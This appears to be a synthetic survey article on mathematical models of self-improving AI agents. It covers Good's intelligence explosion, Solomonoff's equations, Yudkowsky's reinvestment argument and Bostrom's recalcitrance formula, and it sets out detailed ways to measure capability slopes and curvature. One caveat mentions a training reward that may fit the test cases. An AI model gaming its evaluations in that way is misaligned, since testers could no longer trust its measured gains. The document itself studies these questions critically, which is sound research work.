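# Mathematical models of the rate of capability gain in self-improving AI agents

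## Self-improvement as a curve of capability against resources

A self-improving agent is an AI system that uses resources to change itself, by further training or by rewriting its own code, and performs better or worse as a result. Mathematical models of this process describe a curve of capability, measured as a score on a fixed set of tasks, against the resources the agent has used so far, such as money or computing time. Many disputes about self-improving AI concern whether this curve keeps climbing, where it flattens, and whether each gain reduces the resources needed for the next.

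### Two routes: weights and scaffold

A current AI agent is built on a language model, a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The agent also has a scaffold, which consists of the prompts, tools, memory and program code that let the model take actions and check results. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts the field by which of these two parts changes, the weights or the scaffold. An agent can train, producing attempts or practice data and adjusting the weights towards whatever scored well. Or it can leave the weights alone and edit the scaffold, for instance by rewriting a prompt or adding a tool. The paper describes training as slower, with gains that last and spread across tasks, and scaffold editing as faster and easier to undo. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang,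 Yuan and Zhang, 2026) divides the field into four layers (prompts; memory and skills; weights; scaffold code), three of which belong to the scaffold.

*SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) applied scaffold edits and then weight training to one task. The agent read summaries of Chinese criminal cases and had to pick the right charge out of 191. It began at 13.5 per cent accuracy. Scaffold edits, mostly building and tuning a conventional statistical text classifier, raised accuracy to 50.0 per cent, where progress stalled. Training the weights then raised it to 70.1 per cent.

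These numbers have three caveats. A different model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did the diagnosing and rewriting, so it was the whole system of models and code that improved itself. Because the training came second, its effect from the original starting point is unknown. The training reward came from running candidate scripts on the test cases, so part of the last 20 points may come from fitting to those particular cases.

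An agent can also score higher without changing, by making more attempts. Bobadilla-Suarez (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, distinguishes this from retraining and scaffold rewriting. Picking the best answer from several coding agents reaches the best single agent's ceiling sooner but does not exceed it. A majority vote could exceed it if the agents failed on different tasks, but in his tests their failures overlapped too much. On 23 of 55 tasks, most of the 30 agents from one model family failed. Measurements of self-improvement therefore have to hold the number of attempts fixed, so that gains from extra search are not mistaken for improvements in the agent.

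### Slope, proportional growth and elasticity

Suppose an agent solves 40 of 100 test problems, so its capability score, C, is 0.40. It has not yet spent anything on self-improvement, so its cumulative resources, R, are zero. Spending $1,000 on self-improvement raises C to 0.50, and another $1,000 raises it to 0.55. These three points lie on the agent's capability trajectory, C(R).

The slope of the curve is the capability gained per unit spent. Here the agent kept improving, but the slope fell from 0.10 per thousand dollars over the first stretch to 0.05 over the second.

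Proportional growth is the gain divided by the agent's previous score. Going from 0.40 to 0.50 is growth of 25 per cent, while going from 0.50 to 0.55 is growth of 10 per cent. The same absolute gain can therefore be very different in proportional terms, since a gain of 0.05 doubles a score of 0.05 but raises a score of 0.80 by only about 6 per cent. Steady proportional growth is exponential, like compound interest, so a score with a ceiling of 1 cannot sustain it for long.

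Elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a one per cent change in another, with everything else held fixed. Between the agent's second and third checkpoints, R doubled and C rose by a tenth, which gives an elasticity of about 0.14 (the logarithm of 1.1 divided by the logarithm of 2). Elasticity has no units, so it is the same whether R is measured in dollars or cents, but it does depend on where the counting starts. If the accountant had included $10,000 of earlier development costs, the second $1,000 would have raised R by only 9 per cent, and the elasticity would have been about 1.1, even though the agent, the spending between checkpoints and the gain were the same.

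The curve does not show time. An agent that spends its $2,000 in a day traces the same curve as one that spends it over a year. The speed of capability gain is the slope of the curve multiplied by the rate of spending.

### Precursors, from Good to Bostrom

The idea predates any agent that could be measured. The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

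If the first machine builds one that is 10 per cent better, that one manages a further 5 per cent, the next 2.5 per cent, and so on, then every machine improves on its maker but none ever gets more than about 21 per cent above the first. Good's conclusion holds only if the gains do not shrink like this, and he offered no measure of intelligence with which to check. In a sentence that organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* reproduces, he thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first machine within the twentieth century.

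Twenty years later Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, wrote down equations. He imagined machines as capable as a human computer scientist, and asked what would happen if people kept buying them and setting them to work on computer science. Let c be the size of the research community, humans and machines together, with c = 1 at the start. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and let s be spending per year. Then:

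dc/dt = s·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

By the top equation, the community grows as fast as money can buy machines. By the bottom one, the proportional growth of computing power per dollar depends on how many researchers are working on it. Solomonoff set A at 0.1733, so that a community of constant size 1 would double computing power per dollar every four years, as he took the existing trend to be. Substituting one equation into the other and integrating leaves

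dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + s.

Because of the squared term, c reaches infinity at a finite date for any positive spending: once c is large, a community twice the size grows about twice as fast in percentage terms. With s = 0.1, a yearly budget that would buy a tenth of a human-sized research community at starting prices, this takes about eleven years. It takes less than five years with a budget ten times larger, and more than 21 years with one ten times smaller.

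Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity, writing that such a result usually means the equations have stopped being valid. He settled for growth by a factor of at least 100 over the eleven years. His inputs were also guesses. He assumed that hardware equal to a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985 and that its price would fall a thousandfold over the next forty years. In an afterthought, he allowed that the hardware figure might be low by a factor of three to ten. More importantly, the equations assume that a community ten times larger would cut prices ten times faster, which the single historical trend used to set A does not establish. The equations also describe only a growing stock of machines at the human level, not machines that become more intelligent.

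In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) treated the return on "cognitive reinvestment" as the key issue. An AI does mental work, uses the results to improve its algorithms or add hardware, and so becomes able to do more mental work. To describe how much more, he borrowed k from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. A chain reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1.

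For the low case, he supposed that an investment of work returns only its natural logarithm. Investing 1,000 units then yields about 6.91. Adding that yield to the original 1,000 and investing the total yields about 6.915, and further rounds change almost nothing. For the middle case, he pointed to the world economy, which has grown roughly exponentially for decades while reinvesting its own discoveries. For the high case, he cited human evolution, which did not seem to need exponentially more selection for each substantial gain in cognition. He also noted that people have never been able to reinvest their discoveries in bigger or faster brains, whereas an AI might.

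The nuclear comparison also shows that the size of a return is distinct from how quickly it arrives. The first reactor, in Chicago in 1942, had a k of 1.0006, and its neutrons doubled every two minutes because a small share of them were released late. If the prompt neutrons alone had given the same k, they would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, an agent that has to wait for a new chip factory might get the same return per round as one that can edit its own code immediately, but improve much more slowly.

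Yudkowsky did not assign a value to k for any AI system. He left the formal return curves as an open problem and declined to tie the question to one definition of intelligence. He mentioned chess, where exponentially more computing power for a fixed program seems to produce only linear gains in rating. This curve has been measured, but for a program that did not improve itself.

In the best-known formula, from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), the rate of change in intelligence equals optimisation power, the effort going into making the system smarter, divided by recalcitrance, the system's resistance to that effort. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2017) examines how growth depends on recalcitrance when optimisation power is αI + β, where αI is the contribution of a system with intelligence I to its own improvement and β is the contribution of its human developers. If recalcitrance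 is constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises linearly with intelligence, the rate of change in intelligence approaches a constant, so there is no intelligence explosion.

Benthall thought rising recalcitrance was the more likely case, at least for prediction. An agent can't improve on a calculation that is already perfectly accurate, its hardware limits its speed, and it has to get new data from outside. These limits are real, but an agent may start far below them, so its capability may rise a long way before it levels off.

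Benthall also noted that Bostrom gave no units for intelligence, optimisation power or recalcitrance. Without units, the formula cannot be wrong, and *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, marks it as true by definition. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* quotes Bostrom describing his equations as "intended for illustration only". The formula does, however, have the same form as the rule for turning a slope into a speed. If optimisation power is the rate of spending, recalcitrance is one divided by the slope of C(R), so measuring the slope also measures recalcitrance.

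### What spending buys, and whether gains feed back

Recent work models either an individual agent or a whole AI research system. In *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, Chojecki (2025) scores an agent between 0 and 1 on a battery of tasks and plots the score against the total resources spent since a starting date, expressed in a single unit. He calls the slope of this curve the self-improvement coefficient, κ. Economists and modellers of dynamical systems study the whole research system, including its researchers, its computers and the AI tools that increasingly do the work, and examine how the system's output changes its later productivity.

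The two are easy to confuse because both can be called the "rate of self-improvement". Chojecki studies what a unit of spending buys, while the modellers of research systems study whether gains make later gains easier. *Superintelligence 6* illustrates how weak the second effect can be. If Google makes its search engine 10 per cent faster, and its staff spend 0.5 per cent of their working hours searching, the company saves 0.05 per cent of its work time. The elasticity of Google's own productivity with respect to search speed is therefore only 0.005, even though users got a solid improvement.

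Solomonoff's two equations cover both matters. In the first, the gain in the size of the research community, c, per unit of spending is x, which is what a κ-style measurement would capture. The second determines whether x rises because c has risen. Assuming that machines do no research on computing removes this feedback, so that humans alone keep doubling computing power per dollar every four years. With s = 0.1, the values of c with and without this feedback compare as follows.

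| Years from start | No feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.58 | 1.62 |
| 8 | 2.73 | 3.84 |
| 10 | 3.69 | 11.6 |

In both columns, each dollar buys more than the last, so a positive or even rising slope does not prove that there is feedback. After four years the two versions differ by less than 3 per cent, which measurement noise could easily hide. A year after the last row, the version without feedback is at 4.3 and the version with feedback has reached Solomonoff's infinity point.

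## How capability and resources are measured

A slope is the gain in capability divided by the resources used to achieve it. Calculating it requires choosing how to score the agent and which resources to count. Different choices can double the slope for the same agent or make it negative.

### The task battery

Chojecki's capability score is based on a battery, which is a set of tasks with rules for running and scoring them. The tasks, such as filling in web forms or repairing software projects, are grouped into families, one for each domain. For each task, a scoring rule turns the record of an attempt into a number between 0 and 1, and a threshold sets the lowest number that counts as success. The battery also specifies how the tester draws tasks, seeds and drifts. A seed sets the random choices in an attempt so that other people can repeat it. A drift is a deliberate change to the environment,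 such as a renamed field or an extra screen, which causes errors in agents that have memorised one layout. A cost schedule covers everything an attempt uses, including fees for outside software, time on graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run most AI models) and a human operator's time.

Chojecki also requires at least five tasks in each family, drifts that cover the whole range the tester cares about, and a cost schedule that stays fixed while people are comparing results. The tester must publish the seeds and keep snapshots of the environment. Scoring rules must be "proper", meaning that an agent asked for a probability gets its best expected score by giving its actual estimate.

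These conditions matter more for a slope than for a single score, because an error at one checkpoint looks like a change in the agent. If the drifts are milder the second time, an agent that hasn't changed will appear to have improved. Chojecki proposes testing a frozen copy of the agent alongside the updated one. In his example, an agent adds a new search index and its score on a retrieval test rises from 0.78 to 0.84, while the frozen copy's score rises from 0.78 to 0.80. The new index therefore accounts for 0.04 of the 0.06 gain.

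Chance also affects the measured gain. Suppose the agent from the earlier example, which went from 0.50 to 0.55, attempted 100 freshly drawn problems once at each checkpoint. The standard error of the difference would be about 0.07, larger than the gain itself. Using the same problems at both checkpoints and repeating each attempt with several seeds would reduce this error.

### A composite of ten axes

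Chojecki scores agents on ten axes: autonomy, generality, planning, memory, tool use, self-revision, coordination with other agents, physical embodiment, accuracy of probability estimates, and work done per dollar. He rescales each raw result so that a baseline, for instance a well-tuned agent built on one language model, gets 0 and a target such as a team of experts gets 1. Anything below the baseline also gets 0, and anything above the target gets 1. The composite index is a weighted geometric mean of the results:

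C = (x₁^w₁ · x₂^w₂ · … · x₁₀^w₁₀)^(1/W)

Here the x's are the axis scores, the w's are their weights and W is the sum of the weights. By default, self-revision has a weight of 1.5, embodiment 0.5 and every other axis 1, so W is 10.

If an agent scores 0.8 on nine axes and 0 on self-revision, its ordinary weighted average is 0.68, but its geometric mean is 0 because one of the factors is 0. Chojecki intended this as a penalty for lopsided agents, but it also distorts the slope of the index. Raising the self-revision score from 0 to 0.01 lifts the index from 0 to 0.41, while raising it from 0.01 to 0.8 adds only another 0.39.

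Zeros will also be common, because an agent that only matches the baseline on an axis scores 0 on that axis. Chojecki defines his two lowest levels of autonomy as having no self-revision, so every system at those levels has an index of 0, whatever else it can do. Agents without a body would also have an index of 0, so for software he drops embodiment and gives more weight to planning, memory and tool use.

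The self-revision axis has a worse flaw, because it adds up only the gains from changes an agent made to itself during a recent reporting window. An agent on a plateau has no such gains, so its self-revision score and its index are both 0, even if it still does every task as well as before. The index is therefore a poor choice of C for a curve meant to show where improvement stops. Chojecki also defines a plain weighted average of task scores, which has neither problem and suits C(R) better. He tested neither measure on real agents.

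### Costs, points and hours

In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) measures capability by how cheaply AI can do a fixed set of tasks to a fixed standard. For each task, he divides the lowest cost at the starting date by the lowest cost now and takes the natural logarithm. The capability coordinate is the weighted average of these logarithms. If the cost of one task falls from $100 to $50 and the cost of another falls from $100 to $25, equal weights give ½ ln 2 + ½ ln 4, or about 1.04. The task costs exclude the cost of improving the agent, which belongs on the other axis.

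Burtsev holds the prices of resources fixed, so cheaper chips alone don't raise the coordinate. A task that was impossible at the start on any budget has no finite starting cost and has to be left out, so the coordinate misses entirely new abilities. Burtsev calls the coordinate "local" and doesn't offer it as a universal measure of intelligence. For his simulations, he sets the present at 0 and the limit of the current research paradigm at 1. On this scale, one unit no longer corresponds to a particular fall in cost.

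The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, compares models that took different tests. It combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, a model with capability E has an expected score on a benchmark of

1 / (1 + e^(−α(E − D)))

where D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. Epoch AI estimates all of these numbers together, then stretches the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet sits at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. The effect of one point depends on the benchmark. Going from 20 to 80 per cent takes about 35 points on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles.

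Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the scale as linear, so a ten-point jump should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on it. This relies on the assumption that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve, and a different curve would space the models differently. The zero point is also arbitrary, so a score of 150 doesn't mean a model is 15 per cent more capable than one scoring 130.

Tracking a self-improving agent with ECI would also be awkward. Every checkpoint would need at least four benchmark scores between 0.1 and 0.9, and its ECI score could shift whenever Epoch AI added data on other models. However, the index is based on the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which uses no information about time or compute, so any trend in ECI scores over time or with compute isn't built into the method.

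METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures capability in human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50 per cent time horizon as the time a human expert takes to do a task that the agent is predicted to complete half the time. METR pays professionals to do the tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. It then fits a curve of the agent's success rate against human time and finds where the curve crosses 50 per cent. The agent usually works several times faster than the human.

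When capability is measured by the length of tasks an AI can complete, some hours are much harder to gain than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the performance of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes. An increase from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold.

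The estimates are also rough. METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR also leaves out attempts in which the human failed. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, accounted for these attempts, horizons rose by 28 to 47 per cent. The doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation of the analysis, because an error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor does not change their proportional growth.

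The horizon has no upper limit in principle, but a task suite can only measure it up to a point. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, and by May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, was published in November. It added tasks that take people far longer and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

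| Scale | Range | One unit |
|---|---|---|
| Chojecki's composite index | 0 to 1 | The whole scale, from 0 to the target on every axis |
| Burtsev's coordinate | No upper limit; 0 at the starting date | A fall in average task cost by a factor of about 2.72 |
| ECI | No limits; arbitrary zero | A twentieth of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 |
| METR's time horizon | From 0, with no upper limit | One more hour (or minute) of human work at 50 per cent success |

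### What to count as spending

Suppose an agent's capability rises by 0.10 in each of two stages of self-improvement. It rewrites its scaffold with a lot of human help in the first stage and trains its weights in the second. Suppose also that a million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) cost $10, a GPU-hour costs $2 and an hour of the operator's time costs $100.

| Unit | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Gain per unit in stage 2 |
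|---|---|---|---|
| Iterations | 10 | 10 | Same |
| Tokens | 20 million | 5 million | Four times higher |
| Operator time | 5 hours | 1 hour | Five times higher |
| Training compute | None | 500 GPU-hours | No comparison possible |
| Dollars | $700 | $1,150 | 39 per cent lower |

Whether an agent's returns are steady, rising or falling depends on the unit used to measure resources. Iterations are the easiest to count, but one might test a single edit and another a thousand. Tokens suit an agent that works mostly by reading and writing, though a large model uses far more computing per token than a small one. Operator time measures how much an agent still depends on people, but an agent could use none and still need a data centre's worth of computing.

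Training compute doesn't depend on prices, so it is good for comparing training runs. However, it leaves out human labor and any improvement that needs no training. On an axis that counts only compute for training the language model, all the gains that Hebbar and colleagues' legal agent made from scaffold edits fall at a single point.

Dollars can measure all of these resources, so they are the best default unit for R. Chojecki formally defines κ using all spending, but elsewhere in the same paper he counts only "agent-initiated" resources, which gives a different value whenever people start some of the work.

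Leaving out the operator's time would reduce the cost to $200 for the first stage and $1,050 for the second. The slope would then seem to fall by 81 per cent instead of 39 per cent, because the calculation would omit the agent's biggest saving, which is four fewer hours of human help.

Failed attempts are also easy to leave out of the resource count. If an agent tries twenty edits that use equal resources and keeps one, counting only that one overstates the capability gain per unit of resources by a factor of twenty. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a human get the same improvement for the same money. The calculation converts human labour, experiments and the AI's running costs to dollars. METR tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible. Human contributors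 needed roughly 16 hours for each one per cent speedup, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. Two of the most active contributors told METR in interviews that most of the time had gone into ideas that didn't work.

The resources an agent uses to improve also include those spent on tests to choose between possible changes, but not those spent on the outside exam that measures C. Leaving out the agent's own tests would understate the resources used by an agent that tests every idea exhaustively. But an agent that tests too little may keep changes that did nothing. In the speedrun, careful checking showed that the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random noise.

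The weakness of measuring resources in dollars is that prices change. If a GPU-hour in the second stage cost $1 instead of $2, the bill would fall from $1,150 to $650 and the slope would be 77 per cent higher, even though the agent and its training were the same. Constant prices, like those in Burtsev's coordinate, remove this effect, but current prices are the right ones for calculating what a real budget will buy. Similarly, if human speedrunners' wages were $75 an hour, they would cost half as much, and the expenditure horizon of an unchanged AI agent would shrink. Prices can also affect the vertical axis, since one of Chojecki's ten axes is work per dollar.

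### Weights can change the sign

Suppose an agent spends $1,000 on self-improvement. Its coding score rises from 0.50 to 0.70, but its score for answering customers falls from 0.80 to 0.65.

| Weights | Before | After | Slope per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% coding, 30% customers | 0.590 | 0.685 | +0.095 |
| 30% coding, 70% customers | 0.710 | 0.665 | −0.045 |

Both slopes are correct. The slope is positive whenever coding has more than three-sevenths of the weight, and someone has to choose that weight. The choice can change the slope's sign unless the agent improves in at least one skill without getting worse in any other.

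An agent's score on a fitted scale can fall even when the agent improves. METR warns that an agent that gets better at very hard tasks can end up with a lower 80 per cent time horizon, because METR's success curve has only two parameters. The extra successes on long tasks flatten the curve, so it crosses 80 per cent at a shorter task length.

Current agents have uneven abilities, and a battery of coding tasks would miss two of their weaknesses. METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. In METR's November update, models also had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports.

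### Can a panel of tests stand in for all of them?

Chojecki (2025), in *Psychometric Tests for AI Agents and Their Moduli Space*, argues that the choice of tests needn't matter much if there are enough of them. He treats every possible battery as a point in a space, with a distance between any two. A panel of batteries is dense enough, at scale δ, if every possible battery lies within δ of one in the panel. If an agent reaches a threshold on the whole panel, Chojecki concludes, then on every battery it scores at least

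threshold − 2Lδ.

The L comes from assuming that the score is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that it changes by at most L per unit of distance between batteries. With a threshold of 0.80, an L of 2 and a δ of 0.05, the agent is sure to score at least 0.60 everywhere. Without the assumption, an agent could pass one battery and fail another that is almost identical, so no finite panel would certify anything. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (Chojecki, 2025) makes the same assumption for a different index, a list of the agent's worst scores in each family.

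The ten-axis index doesn't satisfy it. Generality is the share of task families whose average score reaches a threshold, so with four families a tiny change in one average can move the raw generality score by 0.25. The slope of the geometric mean also grows without bound as an axis score approaches zero. Chojecki avoids that by assuming every axis score is at least some small positive ε, but his original index allows zeros, and the L in his proof grows in proportion to 1/ε.

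The distance is also a problem because it depends partly on the distribution of the agent's own scores on the two batteries. To find out whether an untested battery is close to the panel, a tester would have to run the agent on it, which the panel was supposed to make unnecessary.

Chojecki (2025), in *Mathematics and Coding are Universal AI Benchmarks*, argues that, for Lipschitz scores, some battery of mathematics and coding tasks can approximate any other battery as closely as desired. However, a "coding task" in his proof can be a check for one exact string of output, and enough of those checks can imitate almost any test, so the theorem doesn't show that a high score on ordinary programming benchmarks is evidence of skill in, for example, negotiation.

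Even where the Lipschitz assumption holds, certifying a rate of capability gain takes a denser panel than certifying a capability level. An untested battery's score can differ from the panel's by up to Lδ both before and after self-improvement, so a gain on the panel guarantees a gain elsewhere only if it exceeds 2Lδ, which is 0.20 with the numbers above. An agent that went from 0.40 to 0.50 to 0.55 on every battery in the panel gained only 0.15, so it could still have got worse on a battery outside the panel.

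## Absolute, relative and second-order rates

Once a tester has fixed the battery, its weights and the unit of spending, each checkpoint of an agent is a point on the curve C(R). Suppose an agent scores 0.50 at the start, 0.70 after spending $1,000 on self-improvement, 0.85 after $2,000 and 0.94 after $3,000. Whether its returns are growing or shrinking depends on how the tester expresses the gains.

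### Four ways to express a gain

The absolute rate of gain, κ, is the slope of the curve:

κ = dC/dR

This agent gained 0.20, then 0.15, then 0.09 per thousand dollars.

The relative rate divides the slope by the current score, which is the same as taking the slope of ln C:

(1/C) · dC/dR = d(ln C)/dR

By this measure the agent grew by 40 per cent, then 21 per cent, then 11 per cent. Chojecki doesn't define a relative rate for the whole score, but he uses one for each axis of his composite index, which is the proportional rise in the axis's score per unit spent on it. He suggests splitting a small budget between the axes in proportion to this rate times the axis's weight. But if the budget is too small to change the rates, the index rises most when the whole budget goes to the axis where this product is highest.

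Absolute and relative gains both have to shrink near a ceiling. An agent at 0.94 can gain at most 0.06, however good its next idea is. To correct for this, Chojecki also stretches the score with a fixed increasing function g before taking the slope. The chain rule gives the rescaled rate:

dg(C)/dR = g′(C) · κ

He offers two choices of g. The first is the log-odds, ln(C/(1 − C)), where equal steps multiply the odds (successes per failure) by equal factors. This agent's odds rise from 1 to 2.3 to 5.7 to 15.7. The second is the surprisal, −ln(1 − C), where equal steps cut the failure rate by equal percentages. The agent's failure rate falls from 50 to 30 to 15 to 6 per cent, which is a cut of 40 per cent, then 50, then 60.

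| Gain measured in | First $1,000 | Second $1,000 | Third $1,000 | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute score | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.09 | Falling |
| Relative score | 40% | 21% | 11% | Falling |
| Log-odds | 0.85 | 0.89 | 1.02 | Rising |
| Surprisal | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.92 | Rising |

### Curvature depends on the scale

Curvature is the change in a rate as spending accumulates. For the absolute rate it is the second derivative, d²C/dR², and for a rescaled rate it is d²g(C)/dR². The agent's absolute gains fell by 0.05 and then by 0.06, so its curvature is negative. Its log-odds gains rose by 0.04 and then by 0.13, so its curvature is positive. Applying the chain rule again shows how both can be true:

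d²g(C)/dR² = g′(C) · d²C/dR² + g″(C) · κ²

Around the third checkpoint, C is 0.85, κ is about 0.12 and the absolute curvature is about −0.06. For log-odds, g′ is 7.84 and g″ is 43.1 at that score. The first term, g′ times the absolute curvature, is therefore about −0.47, and the second, g″κ², is about +0.62, so the curvature in log-odds is about +0.15. (The table gives 0.13 because the checkpoints are far apart.) The agent's gains shrink in points but grow in log-odds, because the log-odds value of a point rises faster than the gains shrink.

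An increasing g has a positive g′, so the rescaled rate always has the same sign as κ, and an agent that is improving on one such scale is improving on all of them. The sign of the curvature can change with the scale, because g″ can be positive or negative. Surprisal always adds a positive term to the curvature and ln C always adds a negative one, while log-odds adds a positive term above a score of 0.5 and a negative one below. For example, an agent that goes from 0.10 to 0.20 to 0.32 has rising absolute gains (0.10, then 0.12) but falling log-odds gains (0.81, then 0.63).

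A tester can straighten any curve that keeps rising by replacing each score with the amount of resources the agent had used when it reached that score. Calling an agent's progress "accelerating" therefore means little without a stated scale, and the reason for choosing that scale has to come from something other than the curve.

How the agent is used can supply that reason. A company that pays for single tasks cares about the raw score, and its returns are diminishing. Suppose another company uses the same agent for ten-step jobs, where a job fails if any step fails and the steps fail independently. The share of jobs that succeed is C¹⁰, which rises from 0.1 per cent to 2.8, 19.7 and 53.9 per cent. This company gains about 3 percentage points from the first $1,000, 17 from the second and 34 from the third.

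Chojecki asks testers to publish the scale they use. But in *The Geometry of Benchmarks*, Chojecki also treats two batteries as equivalent if they differ only by an increasing rescaling of their scores. An agent could then be accelerating on one battery but not on an equivalent one, so the sign of the curvature depends on the chosen version of the battery as well as on the agent.

Rescaling can change even the sign of the rate, unless the tester rescales a single overall score. Suppose an agent goes from 0.90 to 0.98 on one family of tasks and from 0.50 to 0.40 on another. Its average score falls from 0.70 to 0.69. If the tester converts each family's score to log-odds before averaging, the average rises by 0.64, because log-odds give much more weight to changes near 1 than to changes near 0.5.

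### Meta-elasticity

Chojecki also defines a "meta-elasticity of improvement", the percentage change in the rescaled rate for each one per cent increase in cumulative resources. If the rescaled rate is κ̃, the meta-elasticity is

(R/κ̃) · dκ̃/dR

and it exists only where κ̃ is positive. At the example agent's third checkpoint, R is 2, the log-odds rate is about 0.95 and its curvature is about 0.13, so the meta-elasticity is about 0.27. Spending another one per cent would raise the rate by roughly a quarter of a per cent. The same formula applied to the raw score gives −1.

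Since R and κ̃ are positive, meta-elasticity always has the same sign as the curvature and depends on the choice of scale in the same way. Like any elasticity, it also changes with the starting point for counting resources. For example, adding $10,000 of earlier costs would raise the log-odds figure to about 1.6.

Chojecki calls improvement with a positive meta-elasticity "autocatalytic", a chemistry term for a reaction whose product speeds it up. The formula contains only scores and spending, so it can't establish that an agent's improvements speed up further improvement. An agent that never changed its training method could also have a positive meta-elasticity if its later problems happened to be easier to fix.

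### From dollars to hours

With v = dR/dt for the rate of spending, the rule for turning a slope into a speed is

dC/dt = (dC/dR) · (dR/dt) = κ · v

Suppose the example agent spends its first $1,000 over ten hours, its second over five and its third over two.

| | κ (per $1,000) | Spending per hour | Gain per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $1,000 | 0.20 | $100 | 0.020 |
| Second $1,000 | 0.15 | $200 | 0.030 |
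| Third $1,000 | 0.09 | $500 | 0.045 |

The agent is getting less for each dollar but improving more than twice as fast by the clock. Differentiating again separates the two causes:

d²C/dt² = (d²C/dR²) · v² + κ · dv/dt

The first term is negative here because returns are diminishing, and the second is positive because spending is speeding up. A chart of scores by date shows only their combined effect, so it can bend upwards just because spending is speeding up.

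Chojecki standardises on the gain per unit of resource in the paper that introduced κ, but Chojecki's *The Geometry of Benchmarks* uses "self-improvement coefficient" for the gain per unit of time. Figures under the two definitions can be compared only if the rate of resource use is also known.

### Estimating a rate from checkpoints

Researchers observe only a few noisy checkpoints on the curve. The simplest estimate of the rate is a finite difference, the change in score divided by the change in spending. For the example agent, the finite differences between neighbouring checkpoints are 0.20, 0.15 and 0.09, and Chojecki suggests taking their median, 0.15.

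He also suggests the Theil–Sen slope, the median of the slopes between all pairs of checkpoints. Four checkpoints make six pairs, with slopes of 0.09, 0.12, 0.147, 0.15, 0.175 and 0.20, so the Theil–Sen slope is about 0.148. Ordinary least squares, which fits the line with the smallest total squared error, gives 0.147.

The Theil–Sen and least-squares slopes differ when a measurement goes wrong. If a fault in the test environment had lowered the last score from 0.94 to 0.54, the Theil–Sen slope would have dropped to 0.08 and the least-squares slope to 0.03. The Theil–Sen slope is less sensitive to a real collapse as well as to a faulty test, so someone has to check which of them caused a low score.

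A single slope also doesn't show whether the curve bends, so Chojecki estimates curvature by fitting a quadratic to the checkpoints near the point of interest. Fitting all four of the example agent's checkpoints gives a curvature of −0.055 on the raw scale and +0.085 in log-odds.

Curvature is much harder to measure than slope. If the agent attempted 100 fresh problems at each checkpoint, its total gain of 0.44 would have a standard error of about 0.055, leaving little doubt that it had improved. But the latest rise in its log-odds gains, 0.13, would have a standard error of about 0.73. One more failure among the last 100 problems would turn that rise into a fall. Reducing the standard error to half the size of the rise would take around 13,000 fresh problems at each checkpoint.

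A bootstrap estimates the uncertainty in a rate by repeatedly resampling the existing measurements, recalculating the rate each time and recording how much it varies. The ordinary version draws days one at a time, which assumes that errors on neighbouring days are unrelated. These errors are often autocorrelated, meaning that each day's error resembles the previous day's. For example, if a website in the test battery runs slowly for a week, all of that week's scores fall.

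Chojecki therefore recommends a block bootstrap, which resamples whole runs of consecutive days, though this method needs far more than four checkpoints. If a tester has 30 daily scores and each error lasts five days, the data contain only six independent errors, and the correct confidence interval for the average score is about 2.2 times as wide as an ordinary bootstrap would give.

Resampling a single run cannot show what would happen if the agent started again. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Only 20 ran the whole process at least twice and tested the results of each run outside that process.

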